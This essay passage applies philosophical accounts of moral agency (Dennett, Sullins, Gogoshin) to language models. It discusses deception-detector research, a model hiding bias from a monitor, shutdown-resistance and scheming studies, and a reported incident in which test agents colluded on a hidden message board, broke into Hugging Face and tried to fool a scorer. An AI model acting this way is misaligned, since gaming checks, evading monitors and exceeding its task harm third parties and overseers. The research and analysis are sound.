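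HAL appears to have it, since it says it can't rid itself of a suspicion about the mission. Dennett therefore considers what a defence lawyer could say for HAL. It might have had an emotional breakdown. Its training might have amounted to brainwashing, so that new evidence could no longer change its mind. Or it might have killed in self-defence, not realising that the crew could reverse the disconnection.

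The brainwashing defence suggests why higher-order intentionality matters. We excuse a brainwashed person largely because he can't reconsider what he has come to want. Sullins doesn't require a robot carer to have this ability to count as a moral agent. Such a robot could keep a patient indoors for years, apparently for his own good, without ever being able to consider whether it should.

A weather program that reports 70% confidence in its own forecast has, in a thin sense, a belief about a belief. Dennett can exclude it from moral agency for the reason he gives about Deep Blue, which monitors itself to avoid searching the same line of play twice. He says this self-monitoring is a fixed policy that Deep Blue cannot flexibly control.

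Pretence is harder to rule out. HAL tells a crew member that it still has the greatest enthusiasm for the mission, and Dennett remarks that this could be sincere or a canned ploy. If we ascribe beliefs about beliefs, like simple beliefs, because they help us predict what a machine will do, we can make the same mistakes about them. For example, a company that can make a robot seem sorry can also make it seem to have thought about why.

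### Reasons of the machine's own

Powers avoids this problem by requiring that a machine really have intentional states, not just that we can interpret its behaviour by taking Dennett's intentional stance. On his account, a computer acts if its own intentional states cause what it does, and it is a moral agent if its action helps or harms a moral patient. He imagines a computer that kills a man called Jones because it represents where Jones is standing and that Jones is to be killed. If an electrical surge had caused the same movements, we wouldn't call the computer an agent.

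Powers doesn't require consciousness. He points out that a book has content without being conscious, but the comparison is weak because the content comes from an author and never makes the book do anything. He makes a stronger point when he separates messages that a computer displays for its users from internal states that guide what it does.

It is less clear how he would identify those states. He can think of no evidence that a computer's states are not meaningful to it, and he adds that we can't inspect other people's reasons either. This is the problem of other minds again, and it means his condition excludes little. He would do better to rely on experiments like the one on the ordinary care robot, in which engineers changed a stored value and the robot's behaviour changed with it.

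Even with such a test, Powers's definition may count too many things as moral agents. A cat that stalks a mouse acts on its own desires and harms a moral patient. Powers says that small children aren't moral agents because they lack the rational capability, and he would presumably say the same about cats. But that would require an agent's reasons to be more than beliefs and desires that cause behaviour.

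Gudmunsen also thinks moral agents need intentional states. He argues that if some states are intentional in an inner sense that goes beyond how they function, moral agents plausibly need those. Anyone who wants to define moral agency by function should therefore deny that any states are intentional in this inner sense. He denies this himself and compares machines with companies. On a widely held view, a company has a goal if it has a state that functions as a goal and that others can suitably interpret as one. By this standard, many artificial agents already have intentional states.

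In 2023, Gudmunsen thought that no machine was a moral agent, because none was both autonomous and adequately responsive to moral reasons. He describes a machine that could respond to moral reasons but wouldn't be responsible, because it would depend on deferring to others about morality.

Sullins requires only that a robot behave as though it had duties. Suppose a doctor orders a care robot to restrain a patient who is terrified but in no danger. A robot could seem dutiful by obeying, but one that responded to moral reasons should at least object.

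### Judging robots as we judge one another

Perhaps these philosophers expect more of machines than we expect of one another. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from P. F. Strawson's idea that responsible agents are fitting targets of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, then asks what we are responding to when we have those attitudes.

Suppose a friend promises to help you move house but stays at a bar instead. You resent it and he feels bad. He shows up the next time, perhaps because he now sees why promises matter, or perhaps only because he doesn't want you to be angry again. You can't tell which, and you probably won't ask. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame mainly shape behaviour, and that someone need only be able to behave reliably according to moral norms to count as responsible. On this view, a robot that could do this would be responsible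 too. Acting for the right reasons is a higher achievement, which Gogoshin calls moral autonomy and doesn't expect of robots.

But we do care about reasons. If you learn that your friend missed the move because a car had hit him, your resentment disappears. Gogoshin accepts that we ask about motives after wrongdoing, but says the answers are unreliable and that we seldom ask why people behaved well. That makes our judgments fallible, but they can still be about reasons as well as behaviour, just as a faulty thermometer still measures temperature.

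Gogoshin's standard also gives odd results about wrongdoers. It treats adults who consistently break moral rules as lacking the capacity that makes people responsible, so we couldn't hold the worst offenders responsible.

Gogoshin takes seriously the worry that blaming robots would achieve nothing. Blame can't hurt a robot, and its victims may get no satisfaction from an apology they regard as a performance. Dina Babushkina and John Danaher warn that people would end up using robots as scapegoats. Gogoshin replies that someone can be responsible even when blaming them is pointless. Gogoshin also proposes "alternative accountability structures", institutions that take responsibility for those who can't. For example, manufacturers might pay into a fund that compensates injured patients.

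The fund would work just as well if robots were accountable only in Floridi's sense, as sources of harm who are not responsible for it. Treating robots this way needn't protect their makers, but it means a robot can count as a "moral" agent by meeting a very low standard.

Gogoshin describes an intermediate position proposed by Daniel Tigard, who separates responsibility for what an action reveals about someone's character, for a lack of regard for others, and for the judgment behind a decision. A machine might be responsible in only one of these ways. A program that ranks patients for surgery might have to answer for judging one case more urgent than another, even if it had no regard for either patient.

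### Five cases compared

Suppose this program runs a hospital's whole waiting list. It moves patients up when their test results get worse, rearranges appointments to make room for them, and alerts a doctor when someone has waited too long. The table compares it with a thermostat, a chess program, a guide dog and a company. The first three answer columns cover Sullins's tests, the fourth covers Dennett's requirement of higher-order intentionality, and the last covers the requirement of consciousness.

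| | Free of direct control | Seems to intend good or harm | Seems to have duties | Beliefs about its own beliefs | Conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | No | No | No evidence |
| Chess program | Yes | No | No | No | No evidence |
| Guide dog | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Very probably |
| Company | Partly | Yes | Yes | Through its members | Only its members |
| Waiting-list program | Yes | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | No evidence |

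A guide dog's owner decides where to go, but the dog may refuse to step in front of a car. The dog seems to want to keep her safe, and its job comes with duties, so it does well on Sullins's tests.

A company can operate without outside control, although its members control it. According to Gogoshin, List thinks companies can make moral judgments through ethics committees and compliance departments. A board can also ask whether the company should want what it has been pursuing, which is roughly what Dennett requires. Semler notes that companies aren't conscious but have conscious members, so a defender of the consciousness requirement could say that consciousness still plays a part.

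The waiting-list program fails Sullins's intention test if the staff could predict its behavior just as well from a scoring rule. Either way, its job doesn't require it to question how it weighs one patient's need against another's.

Adding a consciousness requirement to Sullins's tests would exclude the program and perhaps the company, but not the dog. That is strange if we were worried that being "moral" no longer required much, because a company, unlike a dog, can discuss whether it has treated someone unfairly.

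### What the tests for autonomy and duties can do

Sullins has a fair answer to the complaint that too many things qualify as moral agents. Even on the loosest version of his intention test, which requires only that a machine seem deliberate, his requirement that a machine appear to have duties excludes many of them. Johnson's worm seems intent on doing harm, but it never acts as though it owes anyone anything. The landmine passes the autonomy test, since nobody controls it when it explodes, but it doesn't appear to have duties either.

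The same requirement can exclude too much. A swindler who has never shown any sense of duty is still a moral agent, but an equally ruthless robot would fail the requirement. Sullins could avoid this by requiring only that an agent be *able* to act as though it had duties.

Sullins's standard only partly answers the complaint about the word "moral". A robot that acts as though it had duties must at least respond to someone else's needs, which is more than a chess program does. But it needn't understand why those needs matter or be able to reconsider how it treats people. Sullins could also require moral understanding, as Semler does, and higher-order intentionality, as Dennett does. He still wouldn't have to prove that a robot is conscious, but he could no longer call the modest robots of 2006 moral agents, even "of a sort".

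The autonomy test does little to stop makers from escaping blame. It holds the operators of remote-controlled machines responsible, but nobody was likely to excuse them anyway. For other machines, it may make blame easier to escape. Suppose a company sells one care robot that needs a nurse's approval before it locks a patient's door and another that decides by itself. The second comes closer to passing Sullins's tests, and he thinks programmers are only "somewhat responsible" for what autonomous robots do. The company could then reduce its blame by removing the need for a nurse's approval.

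Johnson would blame the company more for selling a robot that nobody supervises. She is right, and we can agree with her even if we think the robot is a moral agent. Sullins could agree too if he gave up his remark about programmers, since none of his tests depends on it.

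## What happens when the standard is applied to language models?

Sullins had in mind robots with one body, one program and one job. Developers train a language model, which is a large neural network, to continue text, and usually train it further to answer as a helpful assistant. The same model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and may answer as a doctor in one and a pirate in another. So even if we have to explain its behaviour by intentions, we still have to ask whose intentions they are.

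### Do language models leave us another explanation?

People who work with language models routinely explain the models' behavior by beliefs and goals. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a programmer whose AI assistant gets confused. She decides that it thinks she is using one software package manager when she is using another, so she clarifies this in her prompt and tries again. The explanation takes her no effort and shows her what to change.

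On the reading that best fits Sullins's paper, his intention test requires that the programmer have no better explanation, not just that explaining the machine by its intentions be convenient. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, gives a reason to think engineers will never offer her a better one. A useful theory of a device has to be much simpler than a list of everything the device does. But a theory of a large neural network would have to list billions of connection strengths, and the only way to get a prediction from it would be to run the network. Worden compares this to a program that multiplies by looking up stored answers of unknown origin. Even if it gets 120 answers right, we can't trust the next one, because we know of no rule behind them.

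If Worden is right, no short rule will ever replace all talk of what a language model wants, which seems to help Sullins. But Worden also concludes that we can't confidently extrapolate from the tests a model has passed to new cases, and predicting from what the model believes is that kind of extrapolation. If such predictions often work, as Smith and colleagues say, the model's behaviour must have some order that a list of connection strengths doesn't show.

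Beliefs and desires may not be the only way to describe that order. The programmer could explain the mistake without ascribing a belief to the model, by saying that her prompt never mentioned her tool and that most projects in the model's training data used the other one. An explanation based on the prompt and the training is a much more serious alternative to an intentional explanation than a list of connection strengths is.

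### Testing a deception detector

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind needed an account of belief because they wanted to know how anyone could test a deception detector, a tool that would warn developers when an AI system is trying to mislead them. Testing one requires examples that researchers have labelled as honest or deceptive. The team defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something, so the right label depends on what the system believes and wants.

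Like Dennett, they say that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. If we know any two of what the system believes, wants and does, we can often work out the third.

The same deceptive behaviour can have different causes. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may have wanted its owner to think it needed the toilet, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. Smith and colleagues suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, the whining is probably a habit rather than a planned deception.

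Smith and colleagues apply the standard to a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have planned to hide its bias, or it may have picked up a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training was so narrow. One could test this by telling the model that the monitor had been switched off. If the model had planned to hide its bias, it would now have less reason to do so, whereas a habit would probably continue unchanged.

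This method is harder to use on language models than on animals. We can usually guess that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody knows which basic desires to ascribe to a language model, if it has any, so both its beliefs and its desires are uncertain. Contradictions in conversation add to the uncertainty. When a person says one thing and does another, we tend to trust the action, but when a chatbot contradicts itself, we have only two pieces of text, and neither obviously counts as the action.

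A model's beliefs may also change with its prompt. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen and was hard to dissuade without strong contrary evidence or something close to a trick. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was different. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it was wrong about its identity but wasn't lying.

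The model might instead have been following an instruction very faithfully. Smith and colleagues doubt this because, if so, the instruction to pretend should have worked just as well. But a model that follows instructions faithfully might treat "you are Qwen" as a reason to stay in character and "pretend you are Qwen" as permission to stop. The experiment is evidence that the model's belief changed, but it doesn't rule out the other explanation.

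### The model, the conversation and the character

Smith and colleagues take another example from MASK, a set of tests for honesty. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. After a security incident, the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and described itself snapping to attention and showing no hint of adrenaline. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini was writing fiction.

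When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them implausible. Gemini often guessed that the author was an AI safety researcher. After a follow-up message told it to stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its usual identity. The researchers admit that their questions may have suggested that the scene was unreal, but the stage directions had appeared before they asked any.

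The character in this scene intends to deceive the President. It doesn't follow that Gemini intended to deceive anyone, since its only reader was the person who had set up the scene. In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed understanding dialogue with language models in general as role-play. As Freire and colleagues explain it, this account lets us describe a model's humanlike performance without ascribing to it human properties it lacks. "The assistant wants to help" would be like "Hamlet wants revenge", which we can use to follow what happens without supposing that anyone really has the desire.

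The comparison with a fictional character works less well when the character can act outside the fiction. Hamlet's actions affect only the other characters in the play, but an assistant connected to an email account sends real emails. If its apparent wish to help leads it to send one, calling the wish fictional doesn't explain why the assistant sent it.

One could reply that the model is the real agent and the character is only a role it plays. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares a language model to an accomplished actor who can play a gangster or an autocrat. We learn nothing fundamental about what the actor believes or wants from his character's willingness to break a rival's kneecaps, and it doesn't predict what he will do outside the play.

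However, a model may bring its own tendencies to every character it plays. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate what the character contributes from what the model contributes. Six models played characters in 40 stories, and at each of 3,846 decisions the study compared the character's choice with the same model's choice without the character. In about three-quarters of the decisions, the model's default was already something the character would accept. Where the two differed, the model was more cautious than the character.

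This suggests that we shouldn't give the character all the credit or blame. If a model plays a short-tempered nurse who never quite strikes a patient, her restraint may come from the model's training. It is less clear that the model's default behavior shows what it is like underneath, because the way it writes without the character also comes from training and may be another role.

### The resident who planned a party

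In some systems, we can say more exactly where an intention would be. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss language agents, such as the Minecraft player Voyager, in *AI Wellbeing*. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a text description of its job, relationships and goals, and a growing record of what it observes. The program passes the most relevant parts of this text to a language model, which writes the resident's plan for the day and revises it as things happen.

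One resident's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. That resident met all the others, invited them, asked what they would like to do, and worked their answers into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most leading theories the resident wanted to hold a party. On one common theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The resident's visits fit this well. The resident also wanted the party on Dennett's interpretivism, because its conversations had little in common apart from the party, and it would be hard to explain why it held them all without that desire.

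Other theories require something inside the agent that carries the content of a belief or desire. Language agents have an obvious candidate, because their goals and memories are written in sentences that affect what they do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they consider suggest that such systems can have beliefs and desires. The main difficulty comes from theories that require feeling. For example, if wanting a party means being disposed to feel pleasure at the prospect of one, a system that can't feel anything can't want a party.

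In this case, the engineer's explanation is compatible with the intentional one. She would say that the resident's description contained a goal and that the program passed it to the model. We could test whether the goal made the difference by deleting it and seeing whether the invitations stopped. This is List's test for the cause of an action, and it is easy to apply here because anyone can read and edit the text.

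The example also helps identify whose intention it is. If anything wanted the party, it was the language model together with the stored text for the resident planning it. The desire didn't belong to the model alone, because the same model, a version of GPT-3.5, also wrote the plans for residents with other goals. It didn't belong to any single request to the model either, because planning the party took many requests. We could call this combination a character, but not in the sense that Hamlet is one, because its goal affects what the system does next.

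An ordinary chatbot has a weaker version of the same arrangement. The conversation so far serves as the stored text, and any goal that depends on it may disappear when the conversation ends. Someone who asks whether "the chatbot" intended to mislead her therefore probably means the model as it was in that conversation.

### What the ape studies got wrong

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case is persuasive partly because everyone can see the goal. It is much harder to show that a model has a goal its developers didn't give it. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. They think this research has repeated mistakes that psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes human language.

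A chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. Her trainers recorded such successes without working out how often suitable combinations would occur by chance.

Herbert Terrace had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded every interaction and analysed the results. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs. Nim also seemed to produce strings of signs more or less at random until he got what he wanted. One string of 16 signs repeatedly asked for an orange.

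Summerfield and colleagues complain that many studies of scheming rely on anecdotes, lack proper controls, have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describe their results in mental terms that the evidence doesn't support. In one study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects. When it did, they warned that models might hide their abilities from evaluators, but the result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions.

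Summerfield and colleagues also discuss experiments in which a model has a goal but learns that someone wants it to do something else, such as shut down. If it sometimes pursues its original goal, this sounds like resistance. They propose telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another dessert is better. If it wavered between the two in the same way, nobody would call it dangerous, so the first experiment may be frightening because of its story rather than the model's behaviour.

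These controls are useful, but they don't always compare an explanation that involves intentions with one that doesn't. "It was following instructions" can itself describe an intention to do what the user asked, so in many of these cases the choice is between a sinister intention and an ordinary one. This still matters for Sullins, because he requires a machine to seem to intend good or harm, and a model that gives a wrong answer because someone told it to may not seem to intend either.

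Summerfield and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to ascribe mental states to models based on how they function, but they object to doing so before ruling out simpler explanations. Sullins's word "forced" implies the same requirement, but he doesn't say who has to look for simpler explanations or how hard they have to look.

Freire and colleagues are more sceptical. They say that claims about artificial intentionality need independent support and don't follow from our use of intentional words. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched triangles and circles move around a screen described them as chasing and fearing one another. People's willingness to say that a chatbot wants something is therefore very weak evidence that it does. Freire and colleagues also point out in their review that a model which keeps up a convincing conversation for longer may only strengthen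 the illusion.

The review is right about words, but interpretivists rely on more than words. The review describes Dennett's intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what a system is really like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Dennett as saying that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". By this standard, a triangle does no better than a thermostat, because it does very little that we could predict. But treating the Smallville resident as keen on a party helps explain a long series of visits and questions.

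Freire and colleagues also consider Grindrod's theory, which draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that a model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states and the world. If so, its sentence about Paris would really be about Paris. They reply that even if the theory is true, the model may not be using the mapping on purpose. Its sentences might have intentionality, meaning that they are about things, although the model has no intentions. Sullins's robots would then have some real intentionality, but not the kind of intention he has in mind.

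### What researchers find inside the models

If what a chatbot says could come from either the character or the model, one way to separate them is to look at the model's internal activity. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) did this with models that played people from the past. A model playing Darwin, for instance, might agree that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, and the paper examined whether the model also represented this as true.

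They trained a probe on the model's internal activity to tell 800 true statements from 800 false ones, and adjusted the scale so that false statements scored 0 on average and true ones scored 1. Then they took ten historical figures and five general types, such as a typical person of some period, and tested false statements that each would probably have believed.

They also challenged each model on its false claims by telling it that many experts disagreed, and asked it questions whose answers depended on those claims. The table gives results for their larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, after three kinds of extra training. Fine-tuning used 300 questions answered in character. Character training also taught the model a written account of the character's outlook and had it describe itself as that character. The last row comes from a model with emergent misalignment, where narrow training makes a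 model behave badly far more widely. Its claims covered different subjects, and the shift shown is for false claims about historical atrocities.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by false claims | Reasoned from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

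Telling the model to be Darwin made it adopt his identity every time, but again changed its representation of truth very little. The role still had some effect, because for all 15 characters the probe gave higher scores to falsehoods the character would have accepted than to similar ones they would have rejected.

The comparison with an actor fits some of these models better than others. When prompted, Llama could speak as Darwin while still representing most of Darwin's mistakes as mistakes. After character training, it was much more likely to defend those mistakes and reason from them, and its internal activity had also begun to shift. Sturgeon and colleagues relate this to Chalmers's distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it. A model might start by playing a character and, with enough training, become more like it.

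The probe also reveals a difference that behaviour alone wouldn't show. The model with character training stood by its false claims about as often as the misaligned one, but its internal shift was less than half as large. The comparison is only rough because the two models were making different claims.

Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as a convenient label and accept that their probe might track how coherent or likely a statement is instead of whether the model believes it. The model may also not use the information the probe detects, so changing the model's activity provides better evidence. Freire and colleagues describe a model that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and its moves changed when the researchers altered that representation. Other researchers have made models more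 truthful by altering activity along the direction that separates true from false statements.

On a predictive view, a model may have an intention even if no one can find a single inner state behind it. A chess program can keep bringing its queen out early although nothing in its code tells it to. Smith and colleagues use a similar chess example to argue that a model might deceive people fairly regularly without containing anything that a deception detector could pick out. Someone who thinks intentions must be inner causes would say that such a model has no intention to deceive, while Smith and colleagues could say that it has one that is hard to detect.

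### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

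OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to obtain a secret code, or "flag", by exploiting a particular weakness in a piece of software. This was impossible in perhaps 30–40% of the tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

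Wijk and colleagues explain the attack by a motive. They think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less.

The agents' behaviour supports this explanation. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a general way to produce the flags, so they already had something like the answers. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for obtaining a flag improperly. Many then worked on ways to make improper solutions look proper. An agent that cared only about having the right flag would have had little reason to do this.

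They were wrong about the scorer, which made no such check, so it is hard to explain their efforts by what the test really rewarded. We have to mention what they took the scorer to be checking, and that is at least very close to mentioning a belief.

The other main evidence is the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system could give an agent several labels, and it labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

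These figures are less reliable than they look. The investigators didn't have time to check the labels closely. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack, produced the labels, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. The labels may therefore partly repeat the agents' accounts of themselves.

Those accounts may not be accurate either. In a study that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models often changed their answers after receiving a hint, but they mentioned relying on it in their written reasoning in only 20–30% of cases. Smith and colleagues are less worried about this in current models when the reasoning states a deceptive plan outright. Here, the agents' writing also fits their actions, which is a better reason to believe it than the labels alone.

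There may be no exact answer to which motive came first. Wijk and colleagues say the two main motives were often hard to separate, since an agent might want other agents' records to learn about the scorer. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about people. Someone who says he left his keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

### Other ways to explain the attack

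Another possible explanation is that the agents treated requests on the message board as instructions. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they obeyed. However, the AI labels record a direct assignment or a division of labour for only 25 of the 100 agents, and many agents shared discoveries that nobody seems to have asked them for. Training in collaboration might have produced that habit too.

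Cotra also wrote about the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence. When the Effective Altruism Forum reposted her piece, a reader suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. This replaces a complicated set of motives with a single one, but it has difficulty explaining why some agents put their own tasks at risk in experiments that could only help others. Some of these agents wrote that they were doing it for their peers.

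The impossible tasks are also part of the explanation, as Wijk and colleagues say, because an agent that can't succeed honestly is more likely to look for a way to cheat. The tasks help explain why the agents had the motive, so the two explanations don't compete.

According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine agents' reasoning and, separately, to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. The Hugging Face investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. Even if training did reinforce it, the agents could still have had a motive, just as people really do like sugar even though evolution explains why.

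Training would be a rival explanation only if it had given the agents a fixed habit of breaking into things, whatever they stood to learn. We could test this by giving a new group of agents the scorer's code at the start. If they wanted to understand the scorer, most of them should leave Hugging Face alone, while agents with a fixed habit would attack it anyway. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run any test like this on the main model, an unreleased research system that ran about 95% of the agents, because they had no access to it and could study only what it had already done.

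### What the motive was used for

Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including how the agents reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, and whether the test had contributed to the problem. Identifying the agents' motive helped answer these three. For example, many agents were interested in altering the records of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' reasoning about this was aimed at the automatic scorer, and saw only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to avoid human detection, although altering records looks like an attempt to hide from people. This affects what OpenAI should fix first.

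Cotra called the incident a major warning shot, treating it as evidence about what later systems might do. She and her colleagues didn't need to settle whether the agents had original intentionality, and they weren't trying to decide whether an agent was to blame.

We can still apply Sullins's tests to the agents. They pass the test of autonomy because no human directed the attack. The best available explanation of what they did involves an aim, and many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or might be unethical. They seem to have foreseen harm to the company without aiming at it, but that doesn't excuse a person who knowingly harms someone to get what he wants.

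The test of apparent responsibility is harder to apply. The agents often behaved as though they had duties to one another. They held off when another agent asked them to, and some kept working on shared projects to their own disadvantage. As Sullins words the test, such behaviour counts only if the other agents are already moral agents. But some agents also seemed to recognise a duty to a human. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the others first. Another vetoed the email as manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. Such restraint was rare, but Sullins doesn't say how often a machine has to act as though it had duties to pass the test.

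It is unclear what the moral agent was here, if there was one. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out, while hundreds of others, nearly all running on the same model, joined in. The decision to take part therefore seems to belong to each separate run of the model, with its own task and history. But the model also had a tendency to join, since over 90% of the agents active on the board at the time did so quickly. Many of the runs, including the main coordinators of the attack, ended together early on 12 July. The agents that made the decisions are no longer there to answer for them, though OpenAI can change the model so that later agents behave differently.

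## What do people and courts do without deciding whether machines have minds?

Sullins assumes that when a robot is complex enough, observers will have to talk about its intentions. Psychologists have tested whether people do talk about robots this way, whether they mean it literally, and whether they then blame the robot. The experiments most relevant to Sullins date from 2014 to 2021 and used photographs, short stories and humanoid robots. Few participants could have talked to anything like a current chatbot, so the results may not hold for language models.

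### Curiosity or calibration?

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian adults 34 stories about iCub, a childlike humanoid robot, each told in three photographs. Each story came with two explanations of what iCub was doing, one in mental terms such as curiosity or desire and one in mechanical terms such as calibration or a malfunction. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, from 0 (mechanical) to 100 (mental).

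The average score was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side, but averages for individual stories ranged from about 10 to 78. Of the 89 people who had no experience of robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones. They also tended to push the slider towards one end.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes take Dennett's intentional stance towards a robot. One of their tests gives this little support, because it shows only that the average score was above 0, the mechanical end of the slider, and a single response above 0 would be enough to produce that result. The story that scored 78 supports their conclusion better.

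Sullins's paper is best read to mean that a robot passes the intention test only if observers have no better explanation for its behavior. In this study, the researchers always supplied a mechanical explanation, and participants slightly preferred it overall. In some stories they preferred the mental explanation, even though the robot was the same in every story. So how natural it seems to mention intentions depends on the scene and the observer as well as on the robot's complexity.

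The participants didn't have to predict anything, however. Someone who accepts "it is calibrating its motors" as a caption might still not know what the robot will do next, and might then use what it wants to predict that. The study also included no human comparison. When the researchers tried one, participants found it strange to choose mechanical explanations for a person, and the person came to seem robotic. *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska, 2021) presents a second version of the test, developed to measure how people differ in their tendency to take the stance.

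*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes a study in which Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle asked people to explain, in their own words, the behaviour of a human or a robot. The behaviour was equally surprising, intentional and desirable in both cases. Participants used the same kinds of explanation for both, citing beliefs and desires, but they mentioned needs and wants less often for robots. People seem to find it easier to say that a robot thinks the door is locked than that it wants to get out.

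### A robot in charge of the potatoes

Stuart and Kneer wanted to know whether people blame robots because they ascribe guilty states of mind to them. They recruited 614 people in the United States through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and kept 513 after excluding those who answered too fast or failed an attention check.

Each participant read one of twelve versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that could make its own decisions. In half the versions, Jarvis knew about the pollution. In half, a dry season left the fertiliser undiluted and many people fell seriously ill, while in the others heavy rain removed the danger. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, whether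 Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, and whether he wanted to.

The participants judged the action about equally wrong whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. Their judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. They also ascribed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three, although they mostly denied that any of them wanted to pollute the water.

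They blamed the company about as much as the human, and the robot somewhat less in most versions. The difference was clearest when people fell ill. They blamed a robot that knew of the danger less when it made people ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that when there are victims, people look for a human who can answer for what happened, which makes them less willing to blame a machine.

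The evidence for this is thin. The difference was only just statistically significant when the robot knew of the danger (p = 0.047), and it was not significant when the robot didn't know (p = 0.078). If the difference is real, it would be reassuring, because people would be least likely to blame the machine when a human is most at fault.

A related result suggests that blame may not simply follow from what people think the robot knew. When Jarvis knew of the danger and people fell ill, participants agreed less strongly that the robot knew it would pollute the water than that the human knew this. When nobody fell ill, their answers showed no such difference. The weather came later and couldn't have changed what the robot knew. Perhaps people first decide whom they want to hold responsible, then adjust their judgment of what the robot knew.

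### Did they mean "knew" or "'knew'"?

People who say that a robot knew about a danger may mean it literally, or they may be speaking loosely, as when they say that a car doesn't want to start. Stuart and Kneer tested this by showing participants the story again with four statements side by side: that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, "knew" it (in quotation marks), had information that he would, and was aware that he would. They expected participants who were speaking loosely about the robot to prefer the quotation marks or "had information".

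Participants didn't do this. They rated the four statements much alike, and the pattern was no different for the robot than for the human or the company. Stuart and Kneer take this as evidence that people really mean it when they say a robot knows something.

The test doesn't show that much, because participants rated each statement separately rather than choosing between them. Anyone who knows something also has information about it, so a person who agrees with the first statement should agree with the third. The quotation marks may not have worked as intended either. The human employee literally knew about the pollution, so participants who took the marks to mean "not really" should have rated "knew" in quotation marks much lower for him. They didn't, so many of them may have ignored the marks.

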